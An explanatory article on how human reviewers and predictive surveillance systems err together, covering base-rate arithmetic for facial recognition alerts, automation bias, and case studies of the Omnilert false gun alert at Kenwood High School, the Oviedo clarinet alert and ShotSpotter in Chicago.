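# Human review of predictive surveillance: how people and prediction systems err together

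## What the system predicts and what the reviewer is meant to add

A predictive surveillance system monitors people and estimates who they are, how dangerous they are or what they may do. Officials may then act on the estimate. Police forces, border agencies, schools and armies use such systems. Some compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of wanted people. Others look for guns in camera footage, pick out gunshots from street noise, sort air passengers by their bookings, or rate the chance that a violent man will attack his partner again. Usually a person must approve the system's output, or at least can reject it, before any stop, arrest or strike. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop.

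The case for human review is that prediction systems make mistakes, and a sensible person taking a second look should catch a good share of them. How large a share depends on arithmetic that people often get wrong, and on whether the reviewer has information the system didn't use.

### Who, what and what next

Some systems estimate who a person is, for example by comparing a face in the street with faces on a list. Others estimate what is happening now, such as whether the object in a boy's hand is a gun or whether a bang was a gunshot. A third group estimates what a person may do later, such as commit a violent crime.

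When a system identifies a person or detects a present event, someone can check the result right away by asking for a document or looking at the object more closely. A forecast cannot be checked this way because the predicted event has not happened yet. If officers visit a man whom a system rates as likely to shoot someone and find him watching television, they have neither confirmed nor refuted the rating. If the visit deters him from a shooting, nobody will ever know. A reviewer can check only the information behind the forecast at that point, such as whether the conviction in the file belongs to this man.

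Air-passenger screening in the European Union combines these kinds of estimate. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Medlar and colleagues, 2025) explains that national units compare booking data with police databases and can also check it against criteria fixed in advance. A passport may be enough to establish whether a database match is correct. A match with the criteria means only that a booking fits a pattern, and the EU's Court of Justice did not define what would count as a true positive in its ruling on the scheme.

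### From sensor to action

Live facial recognition in British policing shows the whole path from sensor to action, partly because the police have published their terms for it. According to *Terminology* (2022), published by the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, the path begins with a camera covering a "zone of recognition". Software turns each face there into a numerical template, compares it with the faces on a watchlist and produces a score. In other systems, the score may be a risk level for a person, an object or an event. When the score passes a set threshold, the software sends an alert.

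A reviewer then judges the alert. The College calls this step adjudication, and expects officers to consider the person (who may be looking down or wearing a head covering), the algorithm, and conditions such as glare or rain. If the reviewer passes the alert on, a responder acts on it, which may mean a short conversation or a stop at gunpoint. In British street deployments, one officer may do both jobs. Elsewhere, the reviewer may sit in a distant office while the responder drives to the scene.

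Uncertainty tends to get lost between the system's prediction and the officer's response. London's Metropolitan Police list a minimum face-matching threshold of 0.64 for their 2026 deployments. That number measures how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person. Finding out how often alerts at that setting are right requires counting outcomes. A face that scores 0.65 and a face that scores 0.90 both produce an alert. If the reviewer then decides it "could be him", the responder may receive only an instruction to go. Maria Lungu and Steven Johnson, researchers at the University of Virginia, argued in Salon in 2026 that once a system signals a threat, officials stop asking how certain the prediction is and start asking what to do about it. In the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025), the law professor Elizabeth Joh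 calls the passage from machine to officer the "handoff problem". Her example is an officer who concentrates on one part of town because he remembers several past predictions about it, though no current prediction sends him there.

Whoever sets the threshold decides which type of error will be more common. Lowering it produces more false positives, which are alerts about someone or something the system has misclassified, while raising it produces more false negatives, which are real dangers or targets that pass unnoticed. A reviewer can also produce a false negative by rejecting a correct alert. Lungu and Johnson note that vendors or agencies often choose the threshold quietly, although it determines when police action starts.

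It also matters what happens when the reviewer does nothing. If she must approve each case, no action follows until she does. The College of Policing describes live facial recognition as working this way, with an officer manually reviewing the alert before anyone decides to approach the person. If she only monitors the system, with a power to stop it, the system carries on until she intervenes. The two jobs can look much the same on an organisation chart, but the difference matters when she is busy, because a false alert she hasn't examined leads to action if she is only monitoring and not if her approval is required.

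Both jobs differ from systemic oversight, the term *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) uses for studying a system's record over weeks to retrain or redesign it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that checking a sample of past decisions comes too late for the people in the sample.

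### A hundred targets in a million people

In a hypothetical city, a system scans 1,000,000 people, 100 of whom are real targets. The base rate, meaning the share of people scanned who are targets, is one in 10,000. The system detects 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Those rates are respectable, and the College of Policing uses the same two percentages to explain its accuracy measures.

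The system will flag 90 targets and about 1,000 other people. Only about 8% of its alerts are right.

| | Real targets | Other people | Share who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone scanned | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Alerts | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| Alerts passed by a careful reviewer | 85.5 | about 200 | about 30% |
| Alerts passed by a hurried reviewer | 85.5 | about 800 | about 10% |

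The careful reviewer in the table passes 95% of the true alerts and 20% of the false ones. She rejects about 800 false alerts, but also four or five real targets. Each rejection is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's output. Her review is valuable, but seven in ten of the people she passes on are still not targets. The hurried reviewer passes the same share of true alerts but 80% of the false ones, so the people he passes on to the responder are hardly more likely to be targets than those the system flagged.

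Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, gives the general formula. If π is the base rate, s the share of targets the system flags and q the share of innocent people it flags, the share of alerts that are right is sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π)). Equivalently, an alert multiplies the odds that a person is a target by s/q. Here s/q is 900, so an alert raises those odds from about one to 10,000 to about one to eleven. Someone who concludes from a 0.1% false positive rate that an alert is 99.9% certain to be right commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

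Wernick and colleagues cite an estimate that passenger screening with 99.9% accuracy would wrongly flag 500,000 people a year in the EU. The scheme relies on a human recheck to identify these people.

Systems that count coincidences can also flag innocent people by chance. Pollanen imagines one that tracks 1,000 indicators per person, each with a 0.5% chance of an innocent match, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. The chance of innocently matching 15 indicators named in advance is around 3 in 10^35, but because any 15 of the thousand will do, the system flags about 226 innocent people in every million. Heavier surveillance leads to more false alerts. In another of his examples (100 indicators, three matches needed), two neighbourhoods have 100,000 residents each, and people in one are four times as likely to match any given indicator because they are watched more heavily. The system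 produces about 1,400 false alerts in the lightly watched neighbourhood and 32,300 in the other. Both models are idealised and assume that indicators vary independently, and Pollanen argues that the correlations in real data make the problem worse.

Real systems can do far better than the invented one. Most deployments in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) had no false alerts. On one of the worse days, 18 March in Wood Green, cameras scanned an estimated 31,360 faces and produced 22 alerts, two of which police recorded as false. The force lists a false alert rate of 0.006% because it divides false alerts by faces scanned. A responder needs to know the share of alerts that are false, which was 9%. Officers made ten arrests that day and took no action on eleven of the alerts, so they often don't act even when a match is correct.

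The force reported a false alert rate of 0.0003% of more than three million faces for the year to September 2025, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. At that rate, the invented city would have three false alerts alongside its 90 true ones, so about 97% of alerts would be right. This accuracy is not a fixed property of the technology. The South East Londoner, a local news site, puts the Metropolitan Police's false alerts at 87.5% in 2020 and 0.56% in 2025, evidently as a share of alerts.

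How often alerts are wrong depends on the crowd as much as the software. British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. That is also a false alert rate of 0.0003% per face, and 100% per alert. One alert is a tiny sample, but it illustrates how the same error rate per face can go with almost any error rate per alert.

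Figures for what reviewers filter out are much scarcer. The Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London* reports that the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them and spoke briefly to the other six. If review was the reason officers did not stop the four, reviewers passed 60% of the false alerts, which is closer to the hurried reviewer than the careful one. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

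### Two looks at the same picture

The 30% figure may well be too high. Suppose the agency learned that its reviewer passes 20% of false matches by testing her on ordinary pairs of photographs of different people. The software picked these 1,000 strangers out of a million because they look like someone on the list, so a reviewer who sees only the same two images can be misled by the same resemblance. If half of them look so similar that she passes every one, and she passes 20% of the other half, she passes 600 false alerts instead of 200. The share of real targets among the people she passes then falls from 30% to about 12%.

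*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works through a medical example. One person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the two draw on separate evidence, two flags together mean an 83.1% chance. People hope for that increase when they add a human reviewer. But if the doctor reads the same X-ray and reacts to it as the software did, her agreement leaves the chance near 6.5%.

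Amin and colleagues define the marginal value of the AI as the value of using both sources together minus the value of the human's information alone. A reviewer's marginal value can be defined in the same way, as the value of both together minus the value of the machine's output alone. A reviewer who performs very well when tested alone can still add almost nothing by this measure. People are also prone to what the paper calls correlation neglect, treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when both rely on shared evidence. For example, a responder who hears that "the system flagged him and the analyst agreed" may treat this as two pieces of evidence when both judgments came from the same blurry frame.

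Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when people and models tend to err in opposite directions, a decision-maker can devise strategies for combining them that guarantee an improvement. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that models usually beat the average person when both use similar information, and that the potential for joint gains lies in information the person has and the model lacks. The reviewer might have something as ordinary as a second camera angle, a phone number for someone at the scene, or a record showing that the wanted man is already in prison.

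An easier remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the machine's, which the EDPS discusses for work that is not urgent. This keeps the machine's answer from influencing hers. It does not help when the evidence they share is poor, because a bad photograph can mislead both of them even if they judge it separately.

### What a further check is worth

Suppose a responder gets an alert from the careful reviewer, and it has a 30% chance of being right. Suppose also that a wrongful armed stop does 10 units of harm and a missed threat does 50. If the responder makes the stop, there is a 70% chance that the person is innocent, so the expected harm is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the responder does nothing, the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15. Of these two options, the responder should make the stop.

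She may also be able to find out first. A conclusive check would let her stop real threats and nobody else, which brings the expected cost of error down from 7 to zero. So the check is worth making if it costs less than 7, with the danger of delay included in its price. Useful uncertainty is doubt of this sort, which an affordable further check could resolve in a way that would change the action taken. (An inconclusive check is worth less than 7, and possibly nothing.)

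Many doubts are not useful in this sense. If department policy is to send armed officers to every alert regardless of what a check finds, the check makes no difference. Looking again at a still image doesn't help once the reviewer has learned all they can from it, and checking doesn't help with most doubts about what somebody will do next year.

After a hurried review, an alert has a 10% chance of being right. An armed stop then has an expected harm of about 9, against just under 5 for doing nothing, so the responder should not make one on the alert alone. On these figures, a stop is justified only when the chance is above one in six. But the responder hears the same "reviewed and passed" from either reviewer. If she assumes a careful review and gets a hurried one, she will make armed stops that she would have refused had she known the odds.

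The numbers assigned to each harm are invented, and people can reasonably contest them. The person wrongly stopped suffers the harm of the stop, while an agency fears blame for a missed attack, so they would choose different numbers. Somebody worried that police might shoot an innocent person might set the harm of a wrongful stop at 100. Then, at 30%, the expected harm is 70 from stopping and 15 from doing nothing, and a conclusive check is worth up to 15. Somebody else might set the harm of a missed threat at 500. If she had to choose between stopping and doing nothing, she would always stop, but the check would still be worth up to 7 to her because seven in ten of the people she stopped would be innocent. High stakes alone are therefore a poor reason to skip a check, and danger from the delay is a better one.

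Under American law, police need "reasonable suspicion" for a stop, and Joh told the National Academies workshop that the Supreme Court has resisted pressure to quantify that standard.

### Haste, misreading and automation bias

A reviewer might pass 80% of false alerts partly because there is too little time to check them. The 1,090 alerts in the invented city take 36 hours to review at two minutes each, but only nine hours at thirty seconds each. An understaffed office will gradually move towards thirty seconds. About eleven of every twelve alerts are false, so the reviewer spends most of those hours on cases where there is nothing to find.

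Another reason is that the reviewer looks carefully and still gets it wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task and separate whether the relevant cue was available to the reviewer, whether he noticed it, and whether he interpreted it correctly. Haste mostly harms noticing, as when the footage includes a frame showing that the object is a phone but the reviewer never reaches it. If he studies that frame and takes the phone for a gun, he has misinterpreted it. Extra time should help with missed cues but may do little for misinterpretation, which calls for training, clearer standards or a better picture. The pass rate alone does not distinguish the two errors.

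Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output and search less for evidence against it. It can look like a lack of time or poor eyesight. A reviewer who has ten minutes may use only thirty seconds because the software has already produced a result. Or he may examine a dark shape for a long time and see a gun because the label on the screen reads "gun". Experiments have measured such effects, and the EDPS warns that time pressure can make them worse. It also borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make while relying on a system's recommendation. If a reviewer does better when he can't see the machine's output, bias is a likelier explanation than poor eyesight or a lack of time.

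Frequent agreement with the machine does not prove bias. In the London deployments, police record nearly every alert as true, so a perfect reviewer would agree nearly every time. A reviewer can also wrongly approve an alert without misreading the picture. Someone who expects to be blamed for missing a gun, but not for frightening a teenager, may see that the object is probably a phone and pass the alert on anyway.

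## A cancelled gun alert at a Baltimore County school

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a gun detection system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Three reviewers caught the error in about two minutes and cancelled the alert. Police still arrived seventeen minutes after the cancellation and held a group of teenagers at gunpoint.

The alert came from Omnilert, a commercial system that looks for guns in images from a school's existing security cameras. The school system introduced it in 2023 and had it running in every school by spring 2024, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The Baltimore Banner puts the cost at $2.6 million over three years.

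Two sets of people look at an image before anyone is supposed to call the police. When the software finds something that resembles a gun, Omnilert's monitoring team checks the image and forwards it if they think it could be one. Trained staff in the school system's Department of School Safety then validate or cancel the alert. If they validate it, the department calls the police, and if they cancel it, nothing more should happen. Principals and other staff also get the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", in the school system's words.

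### Nineteen minutes

Taki Allen, then 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. His coach had given him a bag of Doritos. Allen said he had finished them and put the bag in his pocket before the police came.

The times below come from the school system, except for the 7:21 dispatch. That time comes from a court complaint the four students filed a year later, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*.

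| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant who works with the schools review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

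At least six police cars came, according to the complaint. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the teenagers to their knees. They found no weapon.

Accounts differ on how many of the four teenagers police handcuffed. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* describes footage of officers handcuffing and searching Allen. According to International Business Times UK, the complaint alleges that officers handcuffed and searched all four. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* also describes the teenagers as "cuffed, detained, and searched", but CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which covers the same suit, reports that police detained four and searched only one.

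### A cancellation on a phone

Maryland's Inspector General for Education, who investigated after several complaints, reported in November 2025 that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. According to the students' complaint, an automated notice of the cancellation then went to the same people.

The principal received the alert as a text message, followed the link to a video, paused it and enlarged the picture. Investigators concluded that someone who zooms in on the student's hand on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. This is an unfortunate design, because a conscientious person would zoom in on a doubtful picture.

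She told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking to police, who said officers had already cleared the school grounds. If she tried the safety staff before 7:17, an answer from them would probably have ended the matter.

The school system has maintained from the start that she didn't know about the cancellation, and the Inspector General accepted that she hadn't seen it. WMAR-2 News' account of the students' suit says she "overrode" the cancellation, and the students' lawyer asks whether she had the authority to do so. International Business Times UK makes a weaker claim, that she did not acknowledge the notice. Someone can fail to acknowledge a notice without having seen it, but overriding a decision normally means knowing about it. Nothing reported from the complaint so far shows that she had read the notice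 when she contacted the resource officer. A court may still hear evidence on this.

The remedy depends on which version is right, though it made no difference to the boys outside. If the principal knowingly overruled the safety office, the remedy is a rule about who decides. But a principal who never saw the cancellation could follow every rule about cancelled alerts and still send for the police, because she would think the alert was live.

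The protocol was not well understood. A spokeswoman for the school system first said that the principal had followed the protocol by going to the resource officer, according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. Within days she clarified that the system expects administrators to work directly with central security staff. If the spokeswoman could get this wrong while answering questions about the protocol, so could a principal looking at a picture of a possible gun.

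### From "might not" to "a person with a weapon"

The principal seems to have had doubts. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, summarising an Ars Technica article, reports that her message to the resource officer said the object "might not" be a weapon. This two-word quotation is second-hand and needs some caution. International Business Times UK and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* also describe the message, but mention only a screenshot from the alert.

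If she did write something like that, the "might not" was lost before police arrived. The resource officer called the precinct, the precinct sent patrol cars, and the first officer came in response to "a suspicious person with a weapon". The public accounts don't establish whether the resource officer left out the doubt, a dispatcher did, or it didn't fit the way police describe calls. But a patrol officer prepares very differently for a person with a weapon than for a person holding something that a principal can't make out.

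The screenshot lost information too. Omnilert listed the alert as cancelled from 7:06, but the screenshot the principal sent didn't show that status. Its recipients had no sign that three people had already examined the same image and rejected it, and they might not have known how old it was. The alert was nineteen minutes old by the time the first officer arrived.

According to the complaint, the resource officer forwarded the image to the police, but the responding officers did not review it before drawing their guns. Body-camera footage shows several of them studying it afterwards and concluding that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. By then they had searched Allen and found no gun, which made the bag easier to recognise, but the students allege that the three reviewers recognised it within two minutes without that knowledge. Looking at the image on the way would have taken the officers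 seconds. If it left them unsure, they could have called the safety office and learned that the alert had been cancelled.

Ten members of the police department had received the alert, and a sergeant had helped to cancel it, 15 minutes before the department dispatched its cars. Lon Engel, the students' lawyer, asks why none of them told the officers on the road. They probably did not know that any officers were on the road, because they had closed the case and the principal's report reached the precinct by an ordinary call rather than through Omnilert. A cancellation notice sent only to the people who received the original alert will not reach a dispatcher who hears about the alert later from someone else.

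According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the Inspector General identified a related weakness: the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

### What the Inspector General found

The school system told investigators that it had trained principals and other administrators in person before switching Omnilert on. It provided no attendance logs, so the investigators couldn't verify this. They found that there had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. UA.News writes that, according to the report, the principal had received no Omnilert training at all.

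The Inspector General recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and that school executives and police train on the protocol twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November. It also said the report confirmed what the school system had already told the public.

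The change of format addresses the missed text message more directly than the other measures. Training would help a principal remember whom to call, but a screen that covers the picture with the word "cancelled" would help even if she had forgotten her training.

According to the complaint, the district had configured Omnilert to notify administrators and police as soon as the company's monitoring team approved an alert, before the school system's own reviewers had made a decision. As a result, at least a dozen people received an image of a possible gun that they were not responsible for assessing. The district could withhold the alert from them until the review is finished. On 20 October, that would have meant a two-minute delay, and the principal would never have received a live alert. In a real attack, however, a principal might need those two minutes to lock the doors. Withdrawing the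 image when an alert is cancelled would avoid the delay, but it would not remove screenshots people had already taken.

The Inspector General found no evidence that Omnilert was biased. The reasoning reported by The Baltimore Banner is that the software considers only a moving object and not a person's race or gender. Investigators attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an unidentified item near his hip or pocket, and not to the bag itself. (Omnilert had blamed the lighting and the colouring of the bag as well as the way he held it.)

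The lack of an input for race is fairly weak evidence on this question, because software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for instance if its cameras render dark hands poorly against dark clothing. A better test would compare false alerts across groups of students, adjusting for how many of each group pass the cameras. Lamont Davis, Allen's grandfather, still believes that race played a part. He also doubts that the principal would have alerted the authorities if the four boys, who are all Black, had been white. Testing the software cannot settle that doubt, because the software did not send the police.

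### Ninety per cent confident and 99% unnecessary

Omnilert has issued thousands of alerts in Baltimore County, and fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. In their lawsuit, the students infer from this that more than 99% were false positives. That is probably close, but an alert can be correct without requiring a police response, as when the system detects the resource officer's own pistol.

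According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Given the system's record and how rare guns are in schools, the actual chance of a gun was far lower than that, unless highly rated alerts are far more accurate than the rest. Someone reading the alert on a phone could easily mistake the rating for the chance of a gun.

Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county gets 12 false positives a day. The figure comes from a lawyer in an ongoing case, but it is consistent with a total in the thousands. It amounts to about one false alert every two years for each of the 9,500 cameras the Inspector General counted. Someone testing a single camera could therefore find the detector excellent even if the whole system interrupted the safety office a dozen times a day.

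Omnilert says this is deliberate. It told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is "the worst possible outcome". This policy is hard to fault as a way of deciding what reviewers should look at. If each of 12 daily alerts takes three people two minutes, as the Kenwood alert did, they use a little over an hour of the county's staff time a day. Few people would object to spending that time for an earlier warning of a school shooting.

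Sending armed officers is a different decision and needs a different threshold. Someone who thinks a missed gun is 50 times as harmful as a wrongful armed stop should send officers on an alert alone only if its chance of being right is above about 2%. Baltimore County's unreviewed alerts fall short of that. Many people would put the ratio at 100 or more when the missed gun may belong to a school shooter, and that could justify sending officers without a review. But police would then point guns at students about a dozen times a day to save a two-minute check.

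A low detection threshold makes sense only if cancellations nearly always reach the people who act on alerts. At 12 false alerts a day, if one cancellation in a thousand fails to reach them, the county will have a needless armed response about every 12 weeks.

People on both sides of the argument cite a January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old killed a classmate. The school's Omnilert system did not detect his gun. Frank Landymore reported in *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* that a survivor is suing Omnilert and the firm that installed the system. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, a Baltimore County councilman gives the miss as a reason to examine the system, and Omnilert replies that the gun was not visible to the camera.

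Antioch shows how terrible a false negative can be, but it is a much weaker argument for lowering the threshold. If the gun was never visible on camera, no setting would have produced an alert. CNN reported a slightly different explanation, that the shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. In that case, a lower threshold might conceivably have flagged the gun, along with umbrellas and phones at the same distance. More cameras, better-placed cameras or a metal detector would be more likely to help.

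### The lawsuit and the replies

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, police officers, the principal and the director of school safety. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order that stops the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve. No court has ruled on the allegations.

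They also quote messages from after the search. The resource officer allegedly wrote to the principal that it had been a bag of chips and not a gun, with a laughing emoji, and she replied "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". If the messages are genuine, they are ugly to read next to the students' account of fearing for their lives, but "thanks for checking" also suggests that she thought she had asked for a check. The boys faced at least six police cars and drawn guns. The phrase is thin evidence of what she was thinking, but it fits with the reported "might not". She may have meant to pass on a question, which the officers took as a fact.

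The school system and the police declined to comment on the suit. Soon after the incident, the police said that their officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". This may well be true of the officers in the cars, but it is harder to accept for the department as a whole, because the cancellation was among the information available to it at the time.

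Omnilert apologised for the students' fear and said that the case shows why human review matters and "why a canceled alert must stay canceled". It also said that everyone who had received the alert was notified of the cancellation, which matches the complaint's account of the messages sent. But nobody had to confirm reading the notice, and it did not stop the principal from passing the picture on.

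Omnilert and the then superintendent, Myriam Rogers, had earlier said that the system worked as designed. In a narrow sense they were right, because the software flagged a doubtful image and the school system's reviewers rejected it. But Omnilert's own monitoring team had already reviewed the image and wrongly passed it. The company said that it had "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun, and that even in hindsight most people would see one. Allen, whom police showed the picture, said that it looked like a bag of chips.

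### A clarinet in Oviedo

Seven weeks later, reviewers for a rival company let a false alert through. On 9 December 2025, police in Oviedo, Florida, received an alert from Lawton Chiles Middle School about a man in camouflage holding a suspected weapon like a shouldered rifle. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) recounts that the school went into lockdown while an officer searched classrooms. He found nobody and heard no commotion. Dispatchers then told him that, on closer review of the image, the rifle might be a band instrument. In the band room, where students were hiding, he found a boy who had been holding a clarinet and was wearing a military costume for a Christmas dress-up day.

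The alert came from ZeroEyes, which employs people with military or police experience to review what its software flags. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder, said the company did not think it had made an error and that it was better to send police than not. The boy had appeared to aim the clarinet at a door, and Alaimo said the image strongly resembled a shooter about to act. He also said superintendents and police chiefs ask for an alert whenever there is "a fraction of a doubt".

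This makes it hard to say whether the analyst misread the picture. He may have taken the clarinet for a rifle, or he may have thought it was probably something else and passed it on because that is what customers want. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union predicts the same behaviour and considers it a flaw. He thinks that when a computer flags a gun and seconds may be critical, an evaluator will err towards calling the object a weapon.

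Alaimo's policy is defensible because a man with a rifle in a school corridor can kill several people in the time it takes to make a phone call. Delay would do far more harm there than it did outside Kenwood, where the alert was already 13 minutes old when the principal reported it. But if analysts forward anything that leaves them a fraction of a doubt, the police learn very little from their approval. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but nobody can judge from that figure how seriously to take its next alert without knowing how many false alerts it sent over the same period.

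A false alert also does harm when nobody draws a gun. Children hid in a band room after a classmate's clarinet set off a gun alert. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warns that false reports risk "alarm fatigue" and dangerous encounters when armed police enter a school expecting a shooter. The principal wrote to parents, asking them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, although the boy had told the officer he was unaware of how he was holding the clarinet.

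The analyst didn't know that students had come to school in costume, which almost anyone in the building could have explained. ZeroEyes could send police at once and call the school office while officers are on their way, so the check need not delay the response. Something like this happened by luck in Oviedo, where the dispatchers kept looking at the image after they had sent the officer and told him about their doubt while he was still searching. At Kenwood, the reviewers cancelled the alert before anyone sent a car, but no one told the officers.

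## Gunshot alerts reviewed in under a minute

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire in city streets. Like the gun detectors at Kenwood and Oviedo, it depends on company reviewers to reject its software's mistakes. These reviewers judge a short recording of a bang, which gives them less information than a picture would, and they aim to decide in under a minute. SoundThinking, the company behind it (formerly also called ShotSpotter), sent its customers 291,726 gunfire alerts in 2021, or about 800 a day. That figure comes from the Associated Press, which obtained the company's confidential manual for reviewers.

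### From a bang to a dispatch

The sensors sit on utility poles and lamp posts. In New York, according to the NYPD (2026), at least three of them must pick up a sharp, sudden sound before the system sends it for review.

The system works out the location mainly from arrival times. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if a bang reaches one sensor half a second before another, its source is about 170 metres nearer to the first. The points that fit that description form a curve on the map. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the source should lie near a point where the two cross. Echoes can spoil the result, since a delay of a tenth of a second changes the calculated difference in distance by 34 metres. The method locates firecrackers as well as it locates pistols, so a precise location is not evidence that anyone fired a gun.

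Software then classifies the sound, and a reviewer in Washington, D.C. or the San Francisco Bay area listens to it. The manual tells reviewers to consider whether the sound has the cadence of gunfire, whether its pattern on the screen looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they are 100% certain. If the audio is compelling enough, it may override everything else.

A reviewer can replay the clip but can't see the street, so however long she listens, she can't find out whether a boy is standing there with a box of fireworks. More time might still help her judge the sound. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that people make more mistakes under great time pressure. Laboratory experiments can isolate this effect better than ShotSpotter's records can.

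In Chicago, an approved alert went to analysts in police district offices, who reported it to the city's dispatchers, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers who had the app also received the alert on their phones and could set off without waiting for a dispatcher. They could therefore be on their way before the analysts shared anything useful they might have known about the street.

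### A firecracker becomes a gunshot

Local police and dispatchers reviewed each potential gunshot until 2011, when the company added its own reviewers. Paul Greene, an employee who often testifies about the system, told a court in 2013 that the software sometimes gave false positives because "it doesn't have an ear to listen". The company prefers to hire former soldiers, police officers and musicians as reviewers. In 2021 it said that reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time.

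That is some evidence that reviewers don't just follow the software, but it doesn't establish that they improve on it. Morrison and his colleagues found in 2022 that every listener they tested was worse at identifying voices than a voice-recognition system working alone. Gunshots may be different, and SoundThinking says its data from millions of incidents prove the value of human review. An independent test could set off fireworks and fire blanks at recorded times, then compare the software's labels with the reviewers'.

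The best-known reversal came in a murder case. In May 2020, the software classified a noise in Chicago as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors later used ShotSpotter data in their case against Michael Williams, then 65, whom they accused of shooting a neighbour, Safarian Herring, in his car. Williams said the bullet had come through an open window. He spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence.

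The reviewer may well have been right that the noise was a gunshot, since Williams and the prosecution agreed that Herring died of a gunshot wound. The prosecution's mistake was about what the recording could prove. It believed that Williams had fired inside the car, but ShotSpotter had warned the city in its contract not to rely on the system, in most cases, to detect shots inside vehicles, according to WTTW News' *A Chicago Man Was Charged With Murder Based on a ShotSpotter Alert*. If the microphones did record the fatal shot, that fits Williams's account better than the prosecution's.

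SoundThinking (2026) says that the live alert didn't lead to the arrest, which police made nearly three months later, and that the company told prosecutors the acoustic evidence didn't support their theory. Chicago agreed in 2026 to pay Williams $500,000, without any finding that his claims were valid.

### What police found in Chicago

The Inspector General looked up the outcome that officers had reported for every ShotSpotter alert Chicago dispatched between 1 January 2020 and 31 May 2021. Investigators also matched the alerts to investigatory stop reports, using the event numbers that officers are supposed to write on those reports.

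| | Alerts | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatched to police | 50,176 | 100% |
| Outcome recorded | 41,830 | 83.4% |
| Evidence of a gun-related crime | 4,556 | 9.1% |
| Matched to at least one stop | 1,056 | 2.1% |
| Gun recovered in a matched stop | 152 | 0.3% |

Leaving out alerts with no recorded outcome raises the share with evidence of a gun crime from 9.1% to 10.9%. The Inspector General also included records that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates, so one shooting could count as several alerts. There were at most 8,379 of these, and removing them all instead would raise the share to no more than 10.9%.

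Some of the other nine in ten alerts may have been for real gunfire. Someone who fires into the air from a moving car may leave no victim and no bullet hole. Revolvers don't eject their casings, and the small brass casings from other guns can be hard to find on a dark street. The 4,556 cases don't all confirm an alert either, because officers looking for a shooter may find an illegal gun that had nothing to do with the noise.

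The 9.1% figure is roughly the product of two unknowns, the share of alerts that were real gunfire and the share of real gunfire that left evidence officers recorded. It could mean that half the alerts were real and about 18% of the gunfire left such evidence, or that 97% were real and about 9% did. The audit's data are consistent with either.

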